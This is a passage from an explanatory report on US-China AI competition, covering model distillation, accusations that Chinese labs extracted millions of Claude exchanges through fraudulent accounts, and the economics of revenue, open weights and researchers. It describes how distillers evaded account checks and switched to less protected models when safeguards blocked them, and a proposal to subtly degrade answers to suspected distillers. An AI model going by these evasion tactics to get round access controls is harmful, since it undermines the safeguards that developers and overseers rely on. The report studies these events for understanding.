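where the sum covers the whole vocabulary. With text alone, training reduces −ln q(x) for the single token the teacher wrote. The two are equal on average, so text carries the same information, but with a lot of noise. If the teacher gives a token a 10 per cent chance, it takes about 900 answers from the same starting point to estimate that figure with a standard error of one percentage point (√(0.1 × 0.9/900) = 0.01). The teacher's probabilities provide it at once. Students can get by with less precision because they also learn from similar passages, but they still need much more material.

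Text is most useful for training a student model when it includes the teacher's reasoning, because the steps show what to try first and when to check for mistakes. 许 (2026) reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* that Anthropic measured the difference this makes. A student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 solved 80.4 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a public software test, compared with 71.8 per cent when trained on summaries of the reasoning. The student therefore failed about 44 per cent more often with summaries, though it still did well.

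Labs routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. DeepSeek's merging of specialist models is also a form of distillation. The dispute is about distilling another developer's models without permission. American developers' terms forbid customers to use outputs to build competing models, and Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

### What distillation can transfer

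Distillation works best when the student model has a good base but lacks training in some skill. DeepSeek tested this in its 2025 paper on R1, using a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. The model scored 47 per cent on the AIME mathematics competition when trained directly with reinforcement learning, and 72.6 per cent when fine-tuned on R1's answers instead, which took much less computation. DeepSeek concluded that distillation was the more efficient choice for small models, but that going beyond the existing frontier might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

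According to Interconnects, the gains are largest in fields where a lab has no training process of its own. They are also unpredictable, because training on a strong model's answers sometimes makes another model worse. Labs have to find out which answers help, and Lambert thinks Chinese labs have become good at this because API access can substitute for chips. A lab that can't buy enough chips to generate its own training data can pay an American lab to generate it.

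Reinforcement learning is harder to replace with another model's answers, because the student has to make its own attempts, which use most of the computation. A teacher's text also doesn't show how its developer designed the network, kept training stable or connected the chips. Moonshot had to solve such problems for Kimi K3 regardless of what it took from Claude.

A student model can surpass its teacher if the developer selects the teacher's best work for training, whereas perfect imitation would only make it equal. If a teacher solves a type of problem 40 per cent of the time, the probability that it succeeds at least once in eight independent attempts is 1 − 0.6⁸, or about 98 per cent. A developer who can check the answers can keep only the correct ones, and a student trained on them may become more reliable than the teacher. For example, Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Opus,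 which Lambert attributes largely to good distillation from Opus within Anthropic.

But selection doesn't help with problems the teacher never solves. A follower also has to wait for the teacher model to be released before collecting its answers and training on them, so a lab that relied on distillation alone would always be at least a few weeks behind. Distillation could still help a lab overtake the teacher's developer if the lab combined the copied skills with a better base model or more reinforcement learning of its own.

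### The accusations from January 2025 to September 2026

According to NDTV, OpenAI began raising concerns privately soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, when OpenAI and Microsoft investigated whether DeepSeek had obtained data without authorisation. In a memo to a House committee on 12 February 2026, quoted by The News, OpenAI said DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from American models for distillation. Google also reported an attack that month, involving 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare.

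On 23 February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Moonshot and MiniMax mainly wanted coding and agent skills. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers and write acceptable replies to politically sensitive questions. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

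In an April memo, White House science and technology director Michael Kratsios described "industrial-scale" campaigns but argued that the resulting abilities might not last as detection improved (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). The State Department then told its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments (TechRadar, 2026).

On 22 July, six days after Moonshot launched K3, Kratsios accused the company of distilling Claude Fable 5 to develop the model. He said the White House had "information" to this effect but published no data with the charge (Washington Examiner, *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*).

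The broadest accusation came on 8 September, when three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies alleged that these companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", a phrase that does not claim Beijing directed the campaigns. They also called distillation the core of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement".

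Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from the same month, has the most detailed figures. It attributes campaigns to seven Chinese labs and gives counts for five. The last column below shows each count divided by the number of days.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
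| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

DeepSeek's total was smaller than Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high. Its 14 days may have been unusually busy, however. The number of exchanges has also risen sharply since February. Lambert had dismissed DeepSeek's earlier 150,000 exchanges as too few to matter much, but DeepSeek made over five times as many on an average day in July. These later exchanges can't have contributed to the preview of V4, which came out in April.

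Anthropic also said that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly answered some of their own customers' requests with Claude and saved the exchanges. In one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests. If any of these came from outside tests, the scores would partly reflect Claude's performance. Tests on downloaded weights, such as CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2, avoid this problem.

### The replies and the quality of the evidence

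None of the three companies accused in February had replied publicly when TechInformed covered the accusations, and none of the six named in September answered The Next Web's requests for comment for *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In its earlier account of R1, DeepSeek mentioned answers from OpenAI models only as part of the web pages in its training data.

The Chinese government answered instead. After the charge against Moonshot, China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and called the practice common in both countries (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). In September the ministry called the new accusations groundless, accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures if it acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation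 claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). The foreign ministry attributed China's progress to scientific self-reliance, according to Osmonbekov. Distillation is common everywhere, but that doesn't address the claim that these companies used fraudulent accounts.

Anthropic's evidence against particular companies is fairly specific. It said in February that details of the requests led to individual DeepSeek researchers and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that the timing of MiniMax's campaign fitted that company's published plans. Anthropic hasn't released the underlying records, so outsiders can't check them, and it has a commercial interest in restricting its competitors. But it says that in some cases other companies saw the same activity on their own platforms, and OpenAI made a similar charge against DeepSeek. Large-scale distillation therefore probably took place,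 even if some of the counts are wrong.

The agencies' account is weaker on details. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, but DeepSeek couldn't have used GPT-5 to train the original R1. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI offers under a permissive licence.

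The agencies also called DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek had already said in its V3 report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. Distillation may have raised the full cost of developing the model further.

Fable 5 had been on general sale for only 37 days when Moonshot launched K3, so Moonshot could have used its answers in late post-training but not in most of the work on so large a model. In its September account of Moonshot's campaign, Anthropic mainly named Opus, an older and weaker line of models. The public case that Moonshot used Fable therefore depends on the government's claim.

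### How much of the catch-up it explains

The amount of data was large enough to matter for post-training. In February, Lambert estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. By comparison, Olmo 3's fine-tuning set contained about 20 billion. On the same assumption, Moonshot's 23 million exchanges from May to July would amount to 230 to 575 billion tokens, less than 2 per cent of the 33 trillion on which DeepSeek pre-trained V4-Pro.

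These totals include many exchanges that didn't supply training examples for a student model, so they partly overstate the amount of copied text. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean data it had already collected. But the totals don't capture all of the labs' dependence on Claude. According to Anthropic, Z.ai also had Claude write practice tasks and judge its models' answers, while Alibaba used it to build reinforcement learning environments and study new model designs. This help speeds up a lab's own research and can't be detected by comparing the finished models' answers.

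People who argue that distillation explains much of the catch-up usually point to uneven test results. Chinese models have often scored well on public benchmarks and worse on held-out and cybersecurity tests. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests how distillation could have produced this pattern in K3. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so training data drawn from Claude's answers would include plenty of ordinary programming but few examples of attacks.

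Anthropic, however, found that a model distilled from a frontier model can gain dangerous abilities in cybersecurity or biology even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning carries over. If so, distillation should have raised K3's cybersecurity scores too, so its weak results aren't a clear sign of copying. Moonshot may have trained K3 less on cybersecurity. K3.1 Pro did far better on one software security test after more reinforcement learning.

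Training on tasks that resemble public benchmarks would produce much the same pattern, and a lab can do that without distilling a foreign model. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, compared distillation itself to schools that prepare pupils for exams without much real learning, in an interview with DW. The similar results of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini don't show whether distillation causes the pattern, because companies often distil their small models from their large ones.

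Benchmark tuning and distillation should produce different results on new tests in familiar fields. Tuning for a public coding benchmark should help little on private coding tasks, while distilling a teacher's coding work should help on both. K3's second place on AA-Briefcase, a private test of office work, counts against narrow tuning, but it fits distillation and Moonshot's own training on office work equally well. A better experiment would train separate copies of one base model on a teacher's answers, on benchmark-like tasks and by reinforcement learning, then compare them on private tests. Outsiders could run it with an open-weight base model.

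The best evidence against distillation as the main cause is Chinese labs' published work. DeepSeek explained how it trained R1 in enough detail for others to use the method, and its compute-saving designs can't have come from an American model's answers. Neaher attributed much of K3's success to Moonshot's talent, infrastructure and resources. Lambert doubted that distillation was crucial to Chinese post-training, though he wrote before Anthropic reported the much larger campaigns of the summer.

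Just Security argues that Chinese efficiency is real but doesn't rest on engineering alone. That fits the evidence better than the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of Chinese development. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the published figures count exchanges and don't measure how much distillation contributed to Chinese AI. A company could gain more from one million good exchanges than from 100 million poor ones.

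### Countermeasures

American labs' first defence is to hide their models' full reasoning, which is what distillers want most. OpenAI has shown only summaries of its models' reasoning since o1, and Anthropic now does the same with Claude. Anthropic's experiment suggests that this reduces what a student model learns, though the answers still have some use for training. From Fable 5.1 onwards, Anthropic has also restricted what new API accounts can do with earlier reasoning, and it uses software to look for attempts to extract that reasoning.

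Account checks are the second defence. Anthropic can demand proof of identity when it sees signs of abuse, and has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attack. Since 24 September it has also charged for some requests that its safeguards block, which makes repeated attempts more expensive.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that these measures have cut the amount of data that distillers collect by about 90 to 99 per cent. The reduction applies to Anthropic's own platform, and a determined company may still get enough data. If a campaign as large as Alibaba's lost 90 per cent of its exchanges, about 15 million would remain over three months, almost as many as Anthropic attributed to three labs combined in February.

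Distillers can also move to a less protected model. According to Anthropic, Z.ai first tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills, but gave up because of Fable's safeguards and turned to Opus 4.6 and another American lab's best model. Restricting a model's release is more effective. Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the general public can't use. But a lab that restricts all its best models loses most of its customers. In April, Toner (2026) described to the Senate a similar trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping products easy to use. Anthropic says it has already given up meaningful revenue by turning away distillers' requests, which amounted to trillions of tokens.

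In September, the agencies also proposed that companies subtly change the answers they give suspected distillers, which could damage a student model without alerting its developer. The Next Web objected that innocent customers would also get worse answers, with no way of knowing. By contrast, customers notice when Anthropic's classifier wrongly blocks a harmless request, which happens to fewer than one in a thousand.

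The US government has mostly responded with warnings and coordination. In the April memo, it promised to share information with American labs and help them work together, according to ASIS International. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions over alleged theft, and President Trump threatened to block American access to Chinese models. Lawfare doubted that the April plan would worry Chinese labs. Lambert thinks distillation would be much harder for governments to stop than chip shipments, because so many people need legitimate access to the same models.

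### Whether Chinese models have slowed

Chinese labs were still making rapid progress in October. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro less than eight weeks after Anthropic's restrictions on new accounts took effect, and the model briefly came close to the best American ones. But Moonshot could have trained it on answers collected earlier in the summer, so the launch doesn't show that the defences failed.

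The first signs of a slowdown came in November, when Z.ai reportedly fell behind schedule with GLM-5.5. That month, Ahmed named the distillation crackdown and chip restrictions among the reasons the Chinese lag could grow. The delay is weak evidence that the safeguards worked, because a model as large as GLM-5.5 needs a lot of compute whatever its training data, and chip restrictions could also have slowed it.

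Which skills improve over the next year should help to distinguish between the two causes. Losing the answers of American models would do the most harm in long agent tasks, where good examples are scarce and software can't easily check every step. It would do less harm in mathematics, where a lab can generate problems and reward correct answers. A chip shortage would slow progress in both areas and also delay new base models.

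Smaller Chinese developers can also train on the outputs of Moonshot's K3. Anyone can download its weights and see the exact probabilities it assigns to each possible next token, which no closed American model provides. Anthropic's and OpenAI's defences against distillation should therefore hurt the leading Chinese labs most, because the others can still use K3 to catch up with Moonshot.

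## Money, open weights and researchers

American labs earn far more than Chinese ones, so they can spend far more on their next models. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 115 times Z.ai's. Chinese labs have partly made up for this by publishing their weights, which brings them users they couldn't have served themselves. But free weights also let other companies earn money from their models, and in 2026 several Chinese labs attached conditions to their weights or kept models closed. China educates more of the world's leading AI researchers than any other country, but more of them work in the United States.

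### Investment

According to Stanford's 2026 AI Index, private AI investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to one (Caixin, *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds*, 2026). These figures cover money that outside investors put into companies, but not state funds or what large companies spend from their own profits, both of which matter a great deal in China.

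Chinese government funds invested $184 billion in AI between 2000 and 2023, according to Caixin. Adding the annual average, less than $8 billion, lowers the ratio to about 14 to one. The recent annual figure was probably higher, since few officials were thinking about AI in 2000. Alibaba's investment plan would add about $18 billion a year. But the American total also omits capital investment by Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, which together spent more than $300 billion in 2025, mostly on data centres. A full count would therefore lower the ratio but still leave the United States far ahead.

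Chinese labs raised money more easily in 2026. Moonshot raised about $2 billion at a $20 billion valuation (Trend Hunter, *Moonshot AI Raises $2B for Its Kimi K2.6 Product*, 2026). Z.ai sold about HK$31.4 billion ($4 billion) of new shares in July (Li, *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%，开放平台及API收入暴增2736%*, 2026). DeepSeek raised 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion). Together, the three raised more than the AI Index total for China's whole industry in 2025. Anthropic raised five times as much in a single round in May.

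### Revenue and the next training run

A lab can pay for research out of what its current models earn, after the cost of running them. If the research produces a better model, more people pay for it, and the lab can afford a larger training run. The companies' latest revenue figures show how unevenly this cycle works:

| Company | Period | Revenue | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion | $46 billion |
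| OpenAI | July to September 2026 | $10 billion | $40 billion |
| Z.ai | January to June 2026 | $142 million | $284 million |
| Z.ai | August 2026 | about $130 million | $1.6 billion |
| Moonshot | April 2026 | – | over $200 million |

Anthropic's figures come from its filing for a stock market listing, which Tully (2026) analysed in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. At the end of 2025, the company took in less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on compute. By the second quarter of 2026, it took in more than $2, which left $6 billion that quarter for salaries, research and everything else. Its official loss for the half-year was $80 billion, but nearly all of this came from revaluing notes that convert into shares. Excluding that and similar items, it made an operating profit of $1.6 billion.

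OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50 per cent to $10 billion in the third quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. But its adjusted losses also grew, according to Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). So even one of the two largest earners among AI labs depends on investors to finance its growth.

Z.ai depends on them much more. Its revenue in 2025 was $105 million, and *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) shows that revenue in the first half of 2026 was five times that of a year earlier. After paying the direct costs of providing its services, Z.ai had 252 million yuan left, enough to cover about 12 per cent of the 2.13 billion yuan it spent on research and development in the same period.

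Z.ai made up the difference on the stock market. Its market value rose from $7 billion at its listing in January to $65 billion on 17 July, according to CAISI. Huxiu's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026) reports that the value briefly passed HK$1 trillion ($128 billion) in June, before the shares lost about 60 per cent. Z.ai sold its new shares in July, at a price a third higher than at the end of August. It spent $317 million on research in the first half, according to Constellation Research's *Z.ai reports first half results, sales surge*. At that rate the sale would pay for more than six years of research, though a larger base model would use up the money much faster.

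Z.ai's valuation looks less extravagant when compared with its most recent sales. At the end of August it was about 45 times the company's annualised revenue, while the $2 trillion valuation that some expected for Anthropic was about 43 times Anthropic's. However, Z.ai's revenue was annualised from one very good month, and Anthropic's from a whole quarter.

### What low prices do

A price cut is expensive for a lab that makes little profit on each token. Z.ai kept 24.6 per cent of its API revenue after direct costs in the first half of 2026. If it cut prices by 10 per cent, the profit on each token would fall from 24.6 to 14.6 per cent of the old price. It would then have to sell 68 per cent more tokens to earn the same profit, and would need chips to generate them.

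Z.ai instead raised its prices by 30 per cent in February, when its coding subscription had 242,000 paying developers, according to the company, which is listed as Knowledge Atlas. By the end of August its average API price had doubled since the start of the year, while the cost of generating a token had fallen by about 80 per cent, according to Li. Customers still bought far more tokens, which suggests that Z.ai could have charged more earlier, at least for coding.

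Low Chinese prices also threaten American labs. *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (Chan, 2026) argues that Chinese models offer about 90 per cent of the capability of American ones at a fraction of the cost, and so undermine the American plan to recover huge investments through fees. Cloutier and colleagues describe a related fear, that models will become interchangeable and frontier labs will lose their profit margins. They wrote in August that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic had built its business.

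This hadn't stopped American growth by the autumn. OpenAI's revenue jumped in the same quarter that K3 came out. Anthropic's growth slowed that quarter, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expected it to pick up again. The greater danger for Anthropic is that Chinese competition could force prices down while its costs stay fixed. It has signed contracts for $630 billion of computing capacity and can't cancel $441 billion (70 per cent) of that. At the second-quarter rate, $441 billion is more than nine years of revenue.

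### Price per token and price per task

Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a third less than K3. According to Willison, this is half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 and the same as GPT-6.1 Sol, one of OpenAI's cheaper models. K3.1 Pro therefore saves money over Opus 5.5 only if it uses less than twice as many tokens on the same task. In Artificial Analysis' tests, K3 was only about 10 per cent cheaper per task than GPT-5.6 Sol.

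Failures also cost money. If an attempt costs c, succeeds with probability p, and leaves someone with a repair costing F when it fails, the expected cost of a finished task is

c + (1 − p)F.

Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model, on 1 December 2026. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that Ergo passed 65 per cent of the tasks in Amazon's coding test, against 85 per cent for Opus 5.5, at a tenth of Opus's cost. If an attempt costs $1 with Opus and 10 cents with Ergo, and each failure costs F dollars to fix, the expected cost per task is 1 + 0.15F dollars with Opus and 0.10 + 0.35F dollars with Ergo. The two are equal when F is 4.50, so Opus is cheaper if a programmer has to spend more than a few minutes on each failure.

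The result is very different if software can detect a failure and try again. With independent attempts, Ergo would cost about 15 cents per success (0.10/0.65) and Opus about $1.18 (1/0.85). Cheap models therefore suit work that a program can check, such as code with good tests. They are poor value for a legal document that a person has to read closely. This limits how much business low prices can take from American labs, whose customers include many large companies. Anthropic says 11,900 businesses each bring it more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025.

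### Why Chinese labs publish their weights

Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed. It attracted so few users that the company released the weights of later ones, according to the technology blog Interconnected. The free weights gave Moonshot publicity that a larger company could have bought. Almost nobody in the United States had heard of the company until programmers abroad found that Kimi models were good and cheap for coding.

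Open weights also give Moonshot extra capacity, since other companies can run the model when Moonshot's own servers are full, as they were in July. Some customers would never send confidential data to a Chinese company, but they can download the weights and run the model themselves. Doing so doesn't rule out bias or hidden flaws in the model.

Outsiders can improve an open model too. Jin and colleagues found that the best versions fine-tuned by other developers matched or beat the official releases in every size class, with the largest gains among small models. Few outsiders can afford to fine-tune a model as large as K3, so Moonshot probably benefits less from their work than Alibaba, which has many small Qwen models.

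Because demand at home was weak, Chinese labs gave up little revenue by releasing their models for free. Chinese businesses have a reputation for being unwilling to pay for software, and in the first half of 2025 Z.ai took in only 29 million yuan from its API and made a slight loss on it. The government also encourages openness. Its AI Plus plan calls for a thriving open-source ecosystem, and Jin and colleagues found that Chinese policy documents link openness to technical standards and self-reliance as well as to growth.

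The main cost of releasing open weights is revenue that goes to other companies. Fireworks, an American company that hosts open models, processed more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August, according to Cloutier and colleagues. That was twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. A developer that publishes its model under a standard MIT licence has no claim on the income other companies earn by hosting it.

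American and Chinese researchers use Chinese open models at similar rates. However, US patents hardly ever mention these models, while they often mention Llama, ChatGPT and Claude. Jin and colleagues suspect that legal reviews and political risk discourage companies from disclosing that they use Chinese models, so the patents probably understate their use.

Moonshot also had to consider misuse before it published K3.1 Pro, because it can't withdraw the weights. The company said it had reduced the hacking material in the model's training (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The model still did far better than K3 on a software security test at its launch. Either Moonshot removed only a narrow set of skills, or much of the ability comes from general programming.

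### Kimi K3's licence

Moonshot AI tried to recover some of the lost revenue through Kimi K3's licence, which lets anyone use, modify and sell the model free of charge, with two main conditions. Companies that sell direct access to language models need a separate agreement with Moonshot if they and their affiliates have revenue above $20 million in any 12 months. Very large commercial products must also display the model's name, a condition carried over from K2's licence.

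The $20 million limit counts all of a corporate group's revenue, even if almost none of it comes from K3. A large cloud company therefore needs an agreement before its first sale. A software company of any size that builds K3 into one feature of an accounting program doesn't need an agreement, because its customers can't control the model directly. A bank that uses K3 only for its own staff is exempt from both conditions.

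Interconnected called the revenue limit "comically low" and expected Moonshot to receive a share of hosting companies' income. OpenRouter listed seven providers of K3 on the day Moonshot published the weights, and most charged the same price as Moonshot (Willison, 2026). With an unrestricted licence, hosts could have undercut one another until prices approached the cost of running the model. The identical prices suggest that the agreements prevented this, although a chip shortage could have had the same effect.

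Some contracts are stricter than the licence for K3's weights. Databricks, an American data company that offers Kimi models, forbids customers to use the outputs to train competing models. The licence contains no such ban, so anyone who runs K3 independently can distil it. American labs impose the same ban as Databricks on their own customers, and they accuse Moonshot of breaking it.

The new agreements also create a legal risk. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has argued that courts might treat a downloaded model as information, which the US government has less power to restrict. A contract between an American host and Moonshot is clearly a business transaction, so the government could block it under existing rules or by putting Moonshot on a sanctions list. Interconnected concluded that Moonshot's attempt to earn more had made the company easier to regulate.

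Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro in early November, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms. It had first offered the model only through its own service, so for almost two weeks nobody else could sell it. A licence covers only the release it comes with, so hosts can't assume that K3's terms apply to later models.

### Closed Chinese models and open Western ones

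Other Chinese labs have restricted their models more severely. Alibaba offered Qwen 3.6-Plus only through its API, and MiniMax banned commercial use of its M2.7 model without written permission, according to Old Zhang's AI Learning, in *Is the Era of Commercial-Ready Chinese Open-Source LLMs Ending?* Alibaba is China's largest cloud company, so it has the chips and customers to sell a model on its own. If it published the weights of its best model, rival clouds could sell that model too.

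Z.ai also kept some of its 2026 models closed, perhaps to protect its API sales. According to its accounts, these rose from 15 per cent of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 86.5 per cent a year later, so a host that offers its model for less now competes with its main business. As Chinese models become good enough for people to pay for, their developers stand to lose more revenue by giving them away. Labs that are short of chips, such as Moonshot, still need outside hosts, which may be why Moonshot chose a licence with conditions over a closed model.

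More Western companies are publishing weights. Amazon presented Ergo as an American alternative to Chinese models. Ergo is close to K3.1 Pro on Artificial Analysis' Progress Index but behind it on two coding tests. The French company Mistral published the weights of Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters, in late October, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). Kimi K3 is almost three times as large, but a larger model isn't necessarily better.

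Amazon can afford to give Ergo away because it also sells the computing power to run it. Nvidia can likewise afford to publish its Nemotron models because it sells chips. The US Department of Energy has started its own programme for open models in science. OpenAI and Anthropic depend much more on selling access to their best models, so they have less reason to give them away. If Ergo's successors catch up with the Chinese models, American businesses that want open weights will no longer have to accept the political risk of a Chinese supplier.

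### Dozens of labs or three

Gul thinks the large number of Chinese labs protects the country, because it has "no single point of failure". Independent labs also try more ideas. If each risky idea has a one-in-five chance of working, ten labs that each try a different one have an 89 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8¹⁰). When a successful lab publishes its method, the others can use it too.

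Pre-training benefits much less from having many labs. Ten labs that each train a large base model repeat most of one another's work, while a single lab with all their chips could train a far larger model. Chinese labs can reduce this waste by building on each other's open models. If they become more closed, each will have to spend more on repeating the others' discoveries, and spreading resources across many labs will become more expensive.

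ByteDance has far more compute than Chinese startups such as DeepSeek, though much less than OpenAI or Anthropic. Merging all the small startups would therefore not create a Chinese lab with as much compute as OpenAI. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent would have to pool their chips to do that, but they compete fiercely and need much of their compute for their own products.

Some of the companies also invest in their competitors. The investment arm of Meituan, which trains LongCat, led Moonshot's $2 billion round, and the state-owned phone company China Mobile took part. In the US, Google and Amazon both own shares in Anthropic.

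Having many labs protects China when one company makes a bad decision or a training run fails, but it offers little protection against shocks that affect all of them. The labs' shared weaknesses are mostly in their supply chain. Most leading Chinese labs use Nvidia chips, many rent data centres abroad, and several have trained on the outputs of the same few American models. The restrictions of autumn 2026 put Z.ai and Moonshot under pressure at the same time.

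The United States has more protection against the failure of a leading lab than its three leaders alone provide, because Amazon, Meta and xAI could hire the lab's staff and have the chips to continue their work. But Anthropic and OpenAI both rely on investors' confidence and on long contracts for computing power, so a collapse in AI investment could hurt both at once.

### Where researchers train and work

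China educates more leading AI researchers than any other country. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2024) covers researchers whose papers were accepted in 2022 by NeurIPS, a major AI conference. Among roughly the top fifth of researchers, 47 per cent had taken their first degree in China and 18 per cent in the United States, but 42 per cent worked in the United States and 28 per cent in China. Among the top 2 per cent, 57 per cent worked in the United States and 12 per cent in China. These figures are several years old and cover only people who publish, which researchers at closed labs now do less often.

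DeepSeek shows that a lab near the frontier no longer needs a foreign-trained staff. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent* (2025), Zegart and Johnston traced the careers of about 200 researchers who wrote the company's papers. More than half had never studied or worked outside China, and about a quarter had spent time at an American institution. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, followed the older pattern of working abroad, at Meta AI and Google Brain, before returning to start a company.

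Chinese research has also become more influential. China produced 41 of the 100 most cited AI papers in 2024, up from 33 in 2021, according to Caixin. Papers that publish useful methods tend to be cited often, and Chinese labs are good at producing them, but citation counts exclude anything that OpenAI or Anthropic keeps secret.

The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States fell by 89 per cent between 2017 and 2025, and by 80 per cent in 2025 alone, according to AI Index figures reported by Caixin. For every 100 people who moved in 2017, about 55 moved in 2024 and 11 in 2025, so about half of the decline came in 2025. The figures cover people from all countries, so they don't show how many fewer came from China.

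Both governments have made such moves harder. Since 2020 the United States has refused visas to some Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that support the Chinese military. In September 2025 it introduced a $100,000 fee for many new applications for the H-1B visa, which technology companies use to hire foreign specialists. The fee came too late to explain most of the 2025 decline. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese officials had told leading AI researchers and founders to avoid travelling to the United States, and other reports said that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports.

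The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace followed 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still at American institutions in 2025. A fall in arrivals from China will therefore take years to reduce the number of experienced researchers in the United States. It could help Chinese labs sooner, because graduates who would once have gone to Stanford or Google can join DeepSeek or Moonshot straight from university.
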